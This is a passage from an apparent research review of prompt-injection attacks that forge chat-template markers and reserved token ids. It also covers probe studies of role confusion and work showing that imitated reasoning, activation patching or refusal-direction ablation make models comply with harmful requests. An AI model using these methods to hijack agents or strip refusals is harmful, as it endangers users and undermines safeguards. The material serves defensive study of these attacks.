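Deng, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection*, had already split forged markers on Qwen3-8B, using cases in which their forged template worked but a plain injected instruction failed. When they broke each marker into single characters, the probability that the model would make the attacker's tool call only fell from 100.00 to 99.99 percent, although the model's attention to the injected text fell from 10.82 to 6.22 on their measure. Removing the markers' brackets instead reduced the probability to 0.05 percent. They concluded that the attack depends on syntax that looks like tags, not on particular reserved tokens.

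Zhan and colleagues argue that this measure was too close to its maximum to show an effect. They selected cases in the same way from their own data and gave the model the opening of a tool call. They then measured how much probability it assigned to the attacker's tool compared with the others on offer:

| Model | Reserved ids | Split into characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 99.998% | 99.860% |
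| Llama-3.1-8B | 95.52% | 55.72% |

The Qwen result nearly matches the one Deng and colleagues reported. But when the model produced its whole output itself, the same split lowered the attack's success rate on Qwen3-8B by 54 points relative to a control with the same number of extra tokens. A model can be very likely to choose the attacker's tool once it has started a tool call and still not start one. Selecting cases as Deng and colleagues did raised the ordinary identity gap on Qwen3-8B from 8.1 to 12.8 points, so the selection didn't hide the effect.

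This explains the null result convincingly, though the two studies may not have measured the same thing. Deng and colleagues describe the probability of a target tool-call token, while Zhan and colleagues supplied the start of the call and measured the choice of tool. The forged templates also differed. In both studies, the visible form of the markers matters a great deal on Qwen3-8B.

A similar ceiling may explain why Yang and colleagues found such a small effect of reserved ids in an independent test. They placed a harmless instruction, to output a fixed string, in text that the model was supposed to classify or answer a question about. They tested the instruction with no marker before it, with the model's own turn markers before it as ordinary tokens, and with the same markers as reserved ids. They ran each version with and without a warning in the system message to treat the user's message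 as data and ignore any instructions in it. The table shows how often the model output the string.

| Model | No marker | Ordinary tokens | Reserved ids | No marker, with warning | Ordinary tokens, with warning | Reserved ids, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 57.8% | 99.0% | 99.7% | 0.0% | 2.4% | 8.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.2% | 99.7% | 100.0% | 3.7% | 50.0% | 98.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 3.0% | 67.2% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 99.0% |
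| Qwen-3.8-27B | 89.9% | 98.0% | 100.0% | 65.2% | 41.2% | 45.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 98.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.3% | 100.0% | 98.3% |

Without the warning, the markers' appearance added 30.4 points on average and their reserved ids added 7.1. On Llama-3.1-8B the ids added 0.3 points, compared with 58 in the InjecAgent test, because the version with ordinary tokens already succeeded 99.7 percent of the time. With the warning, the ids added 48 points on Llama and 76 on Ministral. They added little on Gemma, where the warning stopped nearly everything, or on gpt-oss, where it stopped nothing. A reserved id therefore seems to matter most when the rest of the prompt gives the model some reason to resist but doesn't determine the outcome.

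Reserved ids can also make a forgery less effective. When Yang and colleagues forged a system turn instead of a user turn, without the warning, the average success rate was 46.9 percent with reserved ids and 68.0 percent with ordinary tokens. A reserved marker ends the user's turn in the token stream, whereas ordinary tokens leave the whole forgery inside the current user message, where some models may be more likely to follow an instruction.

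Forged tool results showed the opposite pattern. In the two models whose templates have a tool role, removing the reserved ids reduced the attack success rate from 33.1 to 7.4 percent, almost entirely because of Qwen-3.8-27B. The size and even the direction of the effect can therefore depend on both the model and the boundary the attacker forges.

### What the marker's vector contributes

A reserved id affects the model through the input vector it selects. Zhan and colleagues tested whether this vector was enough to explain the identity gap. They kept the token sequence from the Reserved condition and replaced only the input vector at each forged marker. Every prompt therefore had the same length and the same vectors everywhere else. They tried three replacements:

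- the average of the vectors for the ordinary tokens that spell the marker
- the vector of the ordinary token closest to the marker, as measured by the angle between their vectors
- the vector of a different reserved token

The table shows the attack success rate on all 510 direct-harm cases.

| Input at the marker | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original reserved vector | 84.1% | 98.2% |
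| Average of the ordinary tokens' vectors | 76.9% | 58.4% |
| Nearest ordinary token's vector | 78.2% | 98.4% |
| Another reserved token's vector | 86.9% | 96.1% |
| Marker split into ordinary tokens | 78.2% | 39.8% |

On Llama-3.1, using the nearest ordinary token's vector restored the attack completely, so neither the exact reserved id nor the marker's spelling was necessary. The average of the ordinary tokens' vectors restored only part of the effect, so the attack depended on which vector the model received at that position, not just on receiving a single vector there.

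The Qwen results are harder to interpret because the attack lost only about six points when the markers were split, leaving little to restore. Neither ordinary vector restored those points. This may be because no ordinary token's vector is very close to the marker's. The highest cosine similarity was 0.07, where 1 means two vectors point in the same direction and 0 means they are at right angles.

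The other reserved token was end-of-text on Qwen and the tool-call marker on Llama. The attack stayed at or near full strength with both, even though neither normally opens a user or system turn. Models may therefore treat several kinds of reserved token as a general sign of a boundary and infer the type of boundary from the surrounding text.

The researchers also compared different ways of splitting the same marker, choosing those whose average vector was closest to or farthest from the reserved token's. A closer vector helped the attack by 12 points on Qwen3-8B and 17 on Qwen3-32B, but not at all on Llama-3.1. Restoring the reserved id added a further 43 points on Qwen3-8B, 18 on Qwen3-32B and 47 on Llama-3.1.

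These experiments show that the effect enters the model through the input vector at the marker's position. They don't show what later layers do with that vector, including whether those layers use it to assign a role to the text that follows.

### Before and after instruction tuning

If conversational training gives the vector its influence, a base model should respond to it less than a model trained for conversation. Zhan and colleagues compared three pairs of base and conversational models on 200 cases each. Base models don't reliably end their turns, so the researchers could not compare attack success rates. Instead, they gave both models in a pair the same prompt and the opening of a tool call, then measured each model's preference for the attacker's tool over the user's.

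The measure uses logits, the raw scores a model converts into probabilities. The difference between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. Here the identity gap is the logit for the attacker's tool minus the logit for the user's tool under Matched, minus the same difference under Split. A gap of 0.68, for example, means the reserved ids roughly double the probability of the attacker's tool relative to the user's, because e^0.68 is about 2.

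| Model | Gap in the base model | Gap after instruction tuning | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | +0.15 | +7.82 | +7.67 |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.46 | +0.68 | +1.14 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | −2.60 | +0.33 | +2.92 |

None of the three base models clearly favoured the attacker's tool more when the markers had reserved ids, and two favoured it less. After instruction tuning, all three favoured it more. Tuning did not significantly change the effect of the extra tokens, so the tuned models had not simply become more sensitive to unusual tokenization.

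This fits the researchers' explanation of how the vector comes to influence the model. In conversational training, reserved markers appear only at real boundaries, where a new message often brings new instructions. A model can learn to treat the marker's vector as a sign that such a message is starting, so a forged marker with the same vector has the same effect. But the comparison covers finished models from only two families, so it can't identify which part of later training caused the change.

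The size of the logit gap is also a poor predictor of attack success. Seed-OSS-36B has a smaller logit gap than Qwen3-8B but a much larger gap in attack success. One reason may be that the researchers used Qwen's tool-call format for every model, although Seed-OSS has a different one. The logit test also does not measure whether the model decides to call a tool.

### Tool markers that the standard option misses

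The option that splits special tokens, which Hugging Face added in August 2023 according to Willison, still keeps whole the tool and reasoning markers that many publishers don't register as special. Turning it on therefore doesn't put every self-hosted model in the Split condition. According to Hugging Face's *Tokenizer*, a token can lose its special status but remain an added token, which the tokenizer doesn't split.

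Zhan and colleagues surveyed the tokenizers of 400 of the most downloaded chat models on Hugging Face and grouped those that behaved identically, which left 67 configurations. In 33 configurations, used by 255 of the models, the option missed between 1 and 19 of these markers, with a median of 4. The researchers counted a marker only if someone could introduce it by typing its characters in a message. The option missed markers in Qwen3, GLM-4.5 and Seed-OSS, but not in Llama-3.1 or gpt-oss.

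They then built forgeries from these unprotected markers alone, imitating the end of one tool result and the start of another. The identity gap on direct harm was 11.7 points for Qwen3-8B, 19.9 for Qwen3-32B, 15.7 for GLM-4.5 and 9.4 for Seed-OSS-36B. On every model, these forgeries were 18 to 51 points less effective than a forged system turn. Leaving the tool markers unprotected is therefore a weakness, but a smaller one than leaving the role markers unprotected would be. Even removing every reserved id from untrusted text does not stop an attacker who adapts to the defence.

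### From simulated tool calls to complete tasks

InjecAgent simulates the tool result and checks only whether the model's next output calls the attacker's tool. In nearly every successful attack, the model called no other tool. InjecAgent doesn't execute the call, and the test ends before the agent could detect a problem or fail at a later step.

Zhan and colleagues therefore ran a second test on AgentDojo, a benchmark of multi-step tasks in simulated banking, messaging, travel and office environments. An attack succeeds only if the agent's actions achieve the attacker's goal. Across 409 combinations of a user's task and an injected task, the identity gap was 10.3 points for Qwen3-8B and 6.8 points for Qwen3-32B.

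Among the longer tasks, Llama-3.1-8B was tested only on the banking ones, where the attack succeeded 19.1 percent of the time under Matched and 6.7 percent under Split. This 12.4-point gap is much smaller than the 58.2 points on InjecAgent, but the attack also succeeded far less often overall. Removing the reserved ids prevented about three-fifths of successful attacks in both tests. The effect therefore carries over to longer tasks, but the InjecAgent figures are not estimates of how many attacks the change would stop in a working agent.

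All these experiments require control over the token ids, so Zhan and colleagues ran open-weight models themselves. Hosted services generally accept text and tokenize it themselves, so outside researchers can't compare the two encodings. These services may be vulnerable even if they keep reserved ids out of messages, since Edelman and colleagues found that lookalike markers can mislead closed models too.

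## Probes of which role a model assigns to text

The encoding experiments did not settle whether later layers use a reserved marker's vector to identify who wrote the text after it. Researchers study this with linear probes, simple classifiers that read a property such as role from a model's internal activations. Ye and colleagues used role probes to argue that models assign roles mainly by writing style, and that prompt injection works by making the model assign the wrong role, which they call role confusion. They make a strong case that writing style affects what a model does. Their evidence that markers have little effect inside the model is weaker, and later studies have found traces of the marked role that affect behaviour.

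### What a linear probe measures

A role probe takes a token's vector, h, at one layer of the model. It has a list of weights w and a constant b for each role, and turns the vector into probabilities:

P(role r | h) = exp(w_r·h + b_r) / Σₛ exp(wₛ·h + bₛ)

The sum runs over all the roles. Training adjusts the weights and constants until the probe gives high probabilities to the correct roles on labelled examples, while the language model stays fixed. A probe this simple can succeed only if the activations already contain the information in an accessible form, but its success doesn't show that the model uses that information.

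A probe learns whatever separates its training examples. In ordinary chats, text inside user markers usually looks like a question or request, and text inside reasoning markers looks like working notes. A probe trained on such chats could label nearly every token correctly by detecting style alone, so it wouldn't show whether the model relies on style or on markers.

*Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) demonstrates a similar problem in probes that detect injected text. It measures performance by AUROC, the probability that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. In the usual evaluation, a classifier given only seven numbers about position and text length, with no access to the model, had an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98. When each attack was compared with the same point in the same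 task without an injection, the classifier's AUROC was only 0.65 to 0.75.

### The same web text in five roles

Ye and colleagues avoided this problem by training on text that belongs to no role. For each model, they took 250 passages of up to 1,024 tokens from collections of web text and placed each one in five roles: system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool. A passage's content therefore couldn't predict its label. The resulting 1,250 sequences contained about 1.28 million tokens. The probe received the activations of the passage's tokens but not those of the markers.

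Many reasoning models put their reasoning at the start of the assistant's turn, so the final answer comes later in the stream than other text. As a separate control for position, the researchers put filler of random length in the reasoning block before each assistant passage, and matching filler at the start of the other sequences. They didn't train the probe on the filler.

A token's reasoning score is the probability that the probe gives to the reasoning role. Ye and colleagues call this score "CoTness", after "chain of thought". The other roles have similar scores. The researchers accepted a probe only if it identified roles both in web text it hadn't seen and in real conversations with correct markers. Passing the second test shows that the probe works outside its artificial training data. It doesn't show that the probe responds to markers there, because the style of the text in a real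 conversation matches its markers. The test could even favour probes that respond to style.

### One conversation with three sets of markers

The clearest example uses a conversation in which a beginner asks gpt-oss-20b how to grow tomatoes, then where and when to plant them in Austin, Texas. The conversation has two user messages, two passages of the model's reasoning and two answers. Ye and colleagues ran it through the model with the correct markers, with no markers, and with the whole text inside one user turn. They applied the probe at the model's middle layer and averaged the scores over the tokens of each kind of text.

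| Text and score | Correct markers | No markers | All inside user markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning-style text, reasoning score | 85% | 83% | 85% |
| User-style text, user score | 74% | 75% | 82% |
| Assistant-style text, assistant score | 96% | 92% | 92% |

The probe's scores hardly changed in the second and third versions. If it responded only to markers, its scores should have become uninformative in the second version and indicated the user throughout the third. But reasoning-style text inside the user turn had a user score of only 2 percent. Ye and colleagues conclude that the model has a single internal feature for both text marked as reasoning and text that sounds like reasoning, and that style activates this feature more strongly than markers do.

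In the third version, the model receives what looks like a transcript with several speakers, so the probe might partly measure who is speaking within the transcript. A model could represent this separately from who sent the message, just as a person who finds a transcript in an email can tell which lines came from the questioner and still know that one person sent the email. The scores alone don't show which of the two the model uses when it decides what to obey.

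### User-style text marked as tool output

Ye and colleagues repeated the test with 200 conversations on four open-weight models. They kept the human-written messages but had each model generate its own replies, so that the assistant text was in the model's own style. They then put each whole conversation inside tool markers, as if an agent had fetched it from a web page. The table shows how the probes scored the user-style text.

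| Model | User score, user markers | Tool score, user markers | User score, tool markers | Tool score, tool markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 0.0% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 3.8% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 5.3% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 4.1% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

A probe that followed the markers would have given tool scores near 100 percent in the last column. The false label had even less effect on assistant-style text, which received assistant scores of 85 to 98 percent inside tool markers. The pattern appeared in early layers and continued through the later ones.

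The markers still shifted the activations in the expected direction. Under tool markers, the tool score rose in all four models. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the average user score was about 20 times the average tool score under user markers, but only about four times under tool markers. The results show that style outweighed the markers on this measure.

### Imitated reasoning with and without the style

Ye and colleagues tested whether the assigned role affects behaviour by using an attack that should succeed only if a model mistakes someone else's text for its own reasoning. They took 313 harmful requests from a standard benchmark and added a passage to the user's message that imitated the target model's reasoning and concluded that it should comply. Six OpenAI models complied with at most 4 percent of the plain requests. With the imitation, they complied with about 60 percent on average, ranging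 from 17 percent to more than 80 percent by model. Compliance was 60 percent when the passage gave absurd grounds for complying and 63 percent when it gave plausible ones, so the quality of the argument seems to have mattered little.

The researchers then had another language model rewrite each passage in ordinary prose, keeping its argument but removing the features typical of the target model's reasoning. Success fell sharply in every model, from an average of 61 percent to 10 percent. Because the request and the argument stayed the same, this is good evidence that style was a cause. A rewrite can also make unintended changes, such as to how confident a passage sounds, but the results with absurd arguments make it unlikely that a loss of persuasive content explains the whole fall.

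Partial rewrites showed which features mattered:

| Change to the imitation | Reasoning score | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 61% |
| Pronouns | 75% | 58% |
| One characteristic phrase | 65% | 42% |
| Five characteristic phrases | 60% | 42% |
| Sentence structure | 42% | 26% |
| Full rewrite | 20% | 10% |

The paper attributes these figures to gpt-oss-20b, but the success rates in the first and last rows match its averages for all six models. Elsewhere, it reports a success rate above 80 percent for gpt-oss-20b without a rewrite, and its main analysis gives an average reasoning score of 29 percent for fully rewritten passages. The order of the rows is therefore more informative than the exact numbers. Greater changes to the style came with lower reasoning scores and lower success rates.

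### What the correlations add

Ye and colleagues pooled 626 attack attempts on gpt-oss-20b, which used the original and rewritten passages, and grouped them by reasoning score. Attacks succeeded 9 percent of the time in the lowest group and 90 percent in the highest. The imitations had an average reasoning score of 79 percent, compared with 68 percent for the model's real reasoning.

This correlation adds less to the rewriting experiment than the range suggests. Half the passages were originals, which had high scores and often succeeded, and half were rewrites, which had low scores and usually failed. Combining the two groups would produce a rising curve even if style affected success through a process that the probe doesn't measure. A correlation within either group alone would be better evidence. The scores do suggest a possible mechanism, because the rewriting that reduces success also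 moves the text towards the user role inside the model before it generates anything.

In an agent experiment, Ye and colleagues asked gpt-oss-20b to summarize a web page that contained a fixed command to upload a private file. They surrounded the command with one of 212 templates, some of which said that it came from the user, a tool or the assistant. For each of 1,000 attempts, they averaged the user score over the command's tokens, leaving out the template. Attack success rose from 2 percent in the group with the lowest scores to 70 percent in the group with the highest. Templates that attributed the command to the user made up 24 percent of the total but all of the top 5 percent by user score. Stating a source for the command therefore changed how the model represented the same words.

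Such templates might simply be better attacks for some other reason, so the researchers fitted a regression that accounts for the stated role:

log[p/(1 − p)] = −2.16 + 6.01U + 0.84D_user − 0.64D_tool

Here p is the probability of success, U is the user score on a scale from 0 to 1, and each D is 1 if the template states the corresponding role and 0 otherwise. For a template that attributes the command to the user, raising U from 0.2 to 0.5 raises the predicted success rate from 47 to 84 percent. The user score helps predict success even after controlling for the stated role, but the regression doesn't control for other differences in the templates' formatting and wording.

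Both experiments change the text and observe the activations, but they don't change the activations while holding the text fixed. They therefore can't establish that the role a probe detects causes the attack to succeed. The same features of the text might lead the model to represent a passage as reasoning and, through a partly separate mechanism, to follow it.

### Position and the system role

Style is less useful for identifying system text, because system messages have no single style. Ye and colleagues found that gpt-oss-20b uses position instead. They removed the markers from 200 conversations, shuffled the turns and inserted the model's standard system message, correctly marked, at the 100th token. Unmarked text near the beginning had a system score close to 100 percent, and the score fell steadily for later text. The real system message scored only about 5 percent, much like the text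 before it.

This agrees with the experiments by Wang and colleagues in which a fine-tuned model treated whatever came first as the privileged instruction. It might also help explain why models sometimes fail to give system messages priority. On 160 prompts with conflicting system and user instructions, the ratio of system score to user score predicted which instruction the model would follow (AUROC 0.74) better than the number of tokens did (0.59).

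However, a system message at the 100th token is unusual because software normally puts it first, so the model may have learned to recognize system markers only at the start. An instruction later in the stream may also still have authority despite a low score. In experiments by Laddha and colleagues, gpt-oss models usually followed an operator's line that came last, although it was in a developer message, not a system message.

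### Whether a shared direction means a shared role

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) write in *A Theory of Prompt Injection (and why you should study roles)*, a less technical account of the work, that markers and style project to the same direction in the activations. They infer that a model can't distinguish text that sounds like a role from text that has that role. A simplified example shows that this doesn't follow from the probe scores.

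Suppose an activation consists of two numbers. Reasoning markers add 2 to the first number and nothing to the second. A reasoning style adds 3 to the first and 4 to the second. A probe trained on neutral web text learns to read only the first number, because the markers don't change the second.

| Text | First number (probe's reading) | Second number | Alternative reading: 4 × first − 3 × second |
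|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral text in reasoning markers | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| Reasoning-style text without them | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Reasoning-style text in reasoning markers | 5 | 4 | 8 |

Unmarked text in a reasoning style scores higher on the probe for reasoning than marked neutral text does, while the alternative readout recovers the marker exactly and ignores the style. The effects of marker and style overlap along the probe's direction but are distinct, so a later layer could separate them. Ye and colleagues partly acknowledge this in a footnote that calls the features the same "up to overlapping linear projections". Their conclusion that the boundary doesn't exist in the model's internal representation goes further than the footnote does.

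The identity gap that Zhan and colleagues measured is also evidence that markers leave a usable trace, since reserved ids could not otherwise change how often an attack succeeds. However, the behaviour of gpt-oss-20b suggests that its later layers often use something close to what the probe detects, including style. Testing this requires either a better probe or a direct change to the activations.

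### Probes trained on whole conversations

Edelman and colleagues accept the basic method but describe the original role probes as an "inconsistent interpretability tool". They mainly criticize Ye and colleagues for training on single messages. A single message has only one role, so the probe never has to learn how the activations change when one turn ends and another begins, even though an injection test requires this.

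Edelman and colleagues built artificial conversations with a realistic sequence of user, assistant and tool turns. They filled the turns with random tokens so that the text had no style or meaning. The median turn was 40 tokens long. They trained each probe on about 87,000 such conversations to decide whether a token was inside a tool result. For comparison, they used an earlier method to build 128 probes for Gemma 4 31B and 136 for Qwen3.5-27B, and kept the best one for each model. The probes trained on the artificial conversations were much better at separating clean tool results from successful injections.

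The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using whole conversations, because the new probes also trained on random tokens instead of web text, and on far more data than the 250 documents used for the older ones. It also tested the older probes as detectors, a use Ye and colleagues had left as an open question. But the criticism matters for the individual scores in the tomato and tool-marker tests, which might have been different with other training data.

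The new probes are also evidence of role confusion. They were trained only on random tokens, yet they gave high non-tool scores to injected text that imitated a user, including some with no forged markers. Content seems to shift the activations in a direction that overlaps with the effect of real turns. However, Gemini 3.6 Flash resisted misleading content in the "Who Said What" test, which is still hard to reconcile with a general rule that style dominates.

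### Identical text in the model's own role

Researchers can measure the effect of markers without any conflict from style by putting identical text in different roles and comparing the activations. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) did this with 25 open-weight models from 14 developers in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* They placed the same message in an assistant, user or system turn. In 13 of the models, the activations for the assistant version stood apart from those for the other two.

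They also asked the models who had written the message. Qwen3.8-27B answered "you" with a probability of 0.77 when the text was in an assistant turn and at most 0.07 when it wasn't. Seven models could identify messages in their own role, and all seven were among the 13 with the internal difference. The seven included gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, two of the models in which Ye and colleagues found that style dominates. The two results are compatible, because a model can keep usable information about the marked role even if a conflicting style would outweigh it.

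The researchers then edited the activations of six models. At each layer, they found the eight directions along which the assistant version differed most from the user version, and replaced the assistant version's values along those directions with the user version's. The models then answered "you" at most 7 percent of the time. The reverse change led models to claim a user's message as their own, although the size of this effect varied widely. Changing eight random directions had little effect by comparison.

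The edits also worked in a number-guessing game in which the model was never asked about authorship. In one message, the writer announced having chosen the number. The model should invite the user to guess if that message was in an assistant turn, and should guess if it was in a user turn. In every version of the game that worked without edits, at least one edit changed the model's part as predicted, and none changed it the other way. This is direct evidence that a role assigned only by the template can influence what a model does.

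The study is limited as evidence about prompt injection because it didn't test text whose style conflicted with its markers, and because it mostly concerned the difference between a model's own messages and everyone else's. Prompt injection usually involves the distinction between user and tool messages. The study found no difference in 12 models, but those models may still use the markers. A model passes the test only if the assistant version differs more from the other two than they differ from each other, so a model that separated all three roles equally would fail.

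### Reading which instruction will win

A model could correctly identify who sent each instruction and still follow the wrong one. Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) used probes to study how models choose which instruction to follow in *How Language Models Choose Sides*. They wrote 41 pairs of incompatible instructions, such as "answer in JSON" (a structured data format) and "answer in plain prose", and put one instruction from each pair in the system message and the other in the user message. They used programs to check which instruction each reply followed.

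When the system message and the user's message conflicted, eight models followed the system message between 10 and 96 percent of the time. The effect of the role itself is the difference between this rate and how often each model followed the first instruction when both were in the user's message. The system role raised compliance by 45 percentage points in Gemma-4-31B and 20 in gpt-oss-20b, but lowered it by 29 in Llama-3.1-8B.

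In Llama-3.1-8B, a probe at the last token of the prompt predicted with 97 percent accuracy which of two conflicting instructions the model would follow, where chance is 50 percent. A classifier given only the type of conflict, the style of the two messages and which instruction was in which role reached 80 percent, so the activations added 17 points. The model's decision can therefore be read before it starts its reply, but this doesn't show that the probe reads the roles on which the model based that decision.

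The researchers fitted probes in three ways, which reached accuracies of 81, 92 and 97 percent. The probes' directions were nearly perpendicular to one another, with average cosine similarities of 0.02 to 0.30. Even an accurate probe's direction therefore isn't necessarily the one direction in which a model stores something.

Steering adds a chosen vector to a model's activations while it writes. On four of the conflicts, Llama followed the system message in 13.2 percent of coherent replies without steering. Adding the average of four separate probe directions raised this to 53.0 percent, while adding the direction that best separated the outcomes raised it only to 15.6 percent. Steering never improved two of the eight combinations of conflict and direction. Some apparent successes were also misleading. One steered reply avoided the past tense by using the future, and the checking program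 counted that as the present tense the system message required.

Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Before Actionable*, found a similar gap between what a probe can detect and what changes behaviour. They tested whether probes could tell if a command inside a user's message was an instruction to carry out or part of a text to summarize. They varied quotation marks independently of this distinction, and reversed the association between the two from training to testing. The probes still scored an AUROC of 0.92 on both Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, whereas a classifier using only formatting, length and position scored 0.51.

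They then took pairs of requests that needed different tools, and copied one request's value along the role direction into the other's activations:

h′ = h + d[d·(h_D − h)]

Here h is the activation being changed, h_D is the activation from the other request, and d is a vector of length 1 that points from data towards instructions. In Qwen2.5-7B, copying only the value along d never changed the choice of tool at layers 8 to 16, but changed it in 82 to 98 percent of cases at layers 18 to 22. Copying everything except that value changed it in only 4 to 7 percent. Both requests in each pair were genuine instructions, so a direction that represented only the difference between instructions and data shouldn't have switched the tool. This suggests that d probably carried other information as well.

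Yu and colleagues also reduced the activation along the role direction during attacks on the same model. In a controlled test, the attacks' success rate fell from 46 to 26 percent, with no loss of accuracy on harmless tasks. This is closer to the missing test of role confusion, because the activations changed while the text stayed the same. But the result for a smaller Qwen model was within sampling error. The role also came from the wording of a request instead of the markers around it.

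Two smaller results also give reason not to treat a probe as an explanation of a model's behavior. In *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026), a probe on the early layers of Qwen3-4B could detect whether a prompt contained an attack, but interventions before layer 19 hardly changed whether the model complied. In *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026), changing the role attached to a passage slightly shifted the final-layer activations of a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, but a probe on those activations predicted whether the model would correct an error no better than always guessing the more common outcome. That test used only 30 tasks, and averaging the activations over all tokens could have hidden a signal present in only a few of them.

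### How far the four models generalize

Ye and colleagues probed four models from three developers, with 20 to 120 billion parameters. In all four, user-style and assistant-style text kept their scores inside tool markers. The rest of the theory has narrower support, because the three-condition example, the relation between scores and attack success, and the effect of position all come from gpt-oss-20b. Ye and colleagues note that every model they tested separated user from assistant text well, but that fewer separated reasoning well, and that gpt-oss-20b was unusually good at separating all the roles. Results from gpt-oss-20b may therefore not be typical.

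In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) extended the method to two other models. They adapted the role probes to measure how much injected text resembled system text, and compared 2,000 attacks on each model with 1,000 harmless prompts. If the assigned role matters, successful attacks should differ more from the harmless prompts on this measure than failed attacks do.

| Model | AUROC, successful attacks | AUROC, failed attacks |
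|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0.822 | 0.631 |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 0.802 | 0.757 |

Both differences are in the predicted direction, but Gemma's is small. The attacks also differed in wording, so this is again a correlation. A score for how far the model's attention had moved from the user's task to the injected text identified successful attacks better on both models, at 0.949 and 0.887. A change in assigned role may be only one of several internal changes that accompany a successful injection.

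The main gap in the evidence is on larger and newer models. The imitated-reasoning attack worked on closed models from late 2025, but by June 2026 Ye and colleagues reported that leading closed models mostly resisted it. They suspect that these models have learned to distrust reasoning that doesn't sound like their own, which would still be a judgment based on style. But a model that had learned to rely on the markers would also resist the attack. Telling these explanations apart requires access to the activations, which the developers of closed models don't give to outside researchers.

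## How altered and repeated boundaries change refusal

Boundaries affect whether a model refuses a request as well as whose instructions it follows. Chat models learn in later training to refuse requests for help with serious harm, and a refusal usually begins with the first words of the reply. The model therefore has to choose between refusing and answering by the end of the prompt, where it reads the template region. Researchers have changed the activations in this region, removed or replaced its markers, and filled prompts with repeated turns or repeated words. Several of these changes make models answer requests they would otherwise refuse, although the reasons differ.

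### Why refusal might depend on the template region

In Llama 3's format, the template region has five tokens: the end-of-turn marker, the marker that opens the header, the word "assistant", the marker that closes the header, and a double line break. These tokens are the same after every request, but each can attend to the request, so in later layers their vectors can hold a summary of it. The markers before the request can't hold such a summary, because tokens can't attend to later tokens.

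Safety training nearly always presents a request, then the same template tokens, then a refusal or an answer. A model could learn to refuse whenever a request is harmful, or only when those tokens follow a harmful request. If the template never varies, the training data don't favour the first rule, which is more robust. Similarly, clean conversations don't favour the more robust rule when a model learns to assign roles.

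In *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025) propose that models' refusal decisions depend too heavily on information gathered in the template region. Their experiments build on an earlier method for finding refusal in a model's activations.

### A direction that controls refusal

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the activations at every template token after the instruction. For each layer and position, they computed

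r = (average activation on harmful instructions) − (average activation on harmless instructions)

This gave many candidate directions. The researchers chose the one that best removed and induced refusal on a separate set of instructions without changing other behaviour much.

Without any intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful test instructions. Removing the component along r from every activation sharply reduced refusals, and the models produced unsafe answers. Adding r at a single layer made them refuse harmless requests. One model declined to describe the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Because the text stayed the same, these tests show that the direction r causally affects refusal.

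Arditi and colleagues looked for refusal directions only in the template region, then applied their changes at every position in the prompt and the reply, so their results don't show that this region is special.

*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) extracted the direction again from Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and checked that steering with it and removing it had the expected effects. For Llama, it took the activation five tokens from the end of the prompt, at the marker that closes the user's turn in Llama's template.

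Other work suggests there is more than one such direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal and found a different direction for each. Safety refusals were more alike than refusals of unclear requests or of tasks the model couldn't do. Steering along any of the directions still produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. *Minionese* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Wollschläger and colleagues that found whole families of directions that can control refusal. The original direction is therefore effective for changing refusal but probably doesn't fully describe it.

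### Replacing the information in the template tokens

Leong and colleagues tested the template region separately from the request. They used six models with 2 to 9 billion parameters from the Gemma 2, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families, and paired each harmful request with a harmless one with the same number of tokens.

When a request was harmful, the final token of the prompt directed less of its attention to the request itself. In Llama-3-8B, an average of 0.05 of the attention, out of a total of 1, moved away from the request, and 0.045 of this went to the template region. In Llama-2-7B, 0.178 moved away from the request, but only 0.025 went to the template, while 0.150 went to the first token of the prompt.

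Attention to a token doesn't prove that its information matters, so the researchers also used activation patching, which replaces some activations from one prompt with those from another. In a harmful prompt, they replaced the information that attention heads received from one region with information from the same positions in a harmless prompt. A linear probe on the final token estimated whether the model would comply. In cross-validation, the probe distinguished harmful from harmless requests with 98.7 percent accuracy.

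Patching the template region in a small number of heads moved the probe's output strongly towards compliance. In most models, patching the request had much less effect, even with many more heads. Only the request differs between the two prompts, so any information about harm in the template tokens must have come from the request in earlier layers. The result suggests that the final token receives this information mainly through the template tokens rather than directly from the request.

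The researchers then patched the template region while the models wrote their replies. Without any change to the wording of the harmful requests, the models complied about as often as under three specialized attacks, or more often. Patching outperformed the attacks most clearly on the two Llama 3 models, which had resisted some of them well. Llama-3-8B began one reply to a harmful request with "A simple math problem!" before returning to the request. The phrase probably came from the harmless prompt whose activations the researchers had copied. If so, the template region carries information about the task as well as about whether to refuse.

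Ordinary tokens may be able to play the same role as template tokens. In a case study of Gemma-2-2b, Leong and colleagues ended a harmful and a harmless prompt with the same quotation mark. Patching the activations at this mark had a strong effect in the middle layers, much like patching a template token. The study tested only one pair of prompts, but the result fits other evidence that models store information at punctuation marks.

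### Recognizing harm and deciding to refuse

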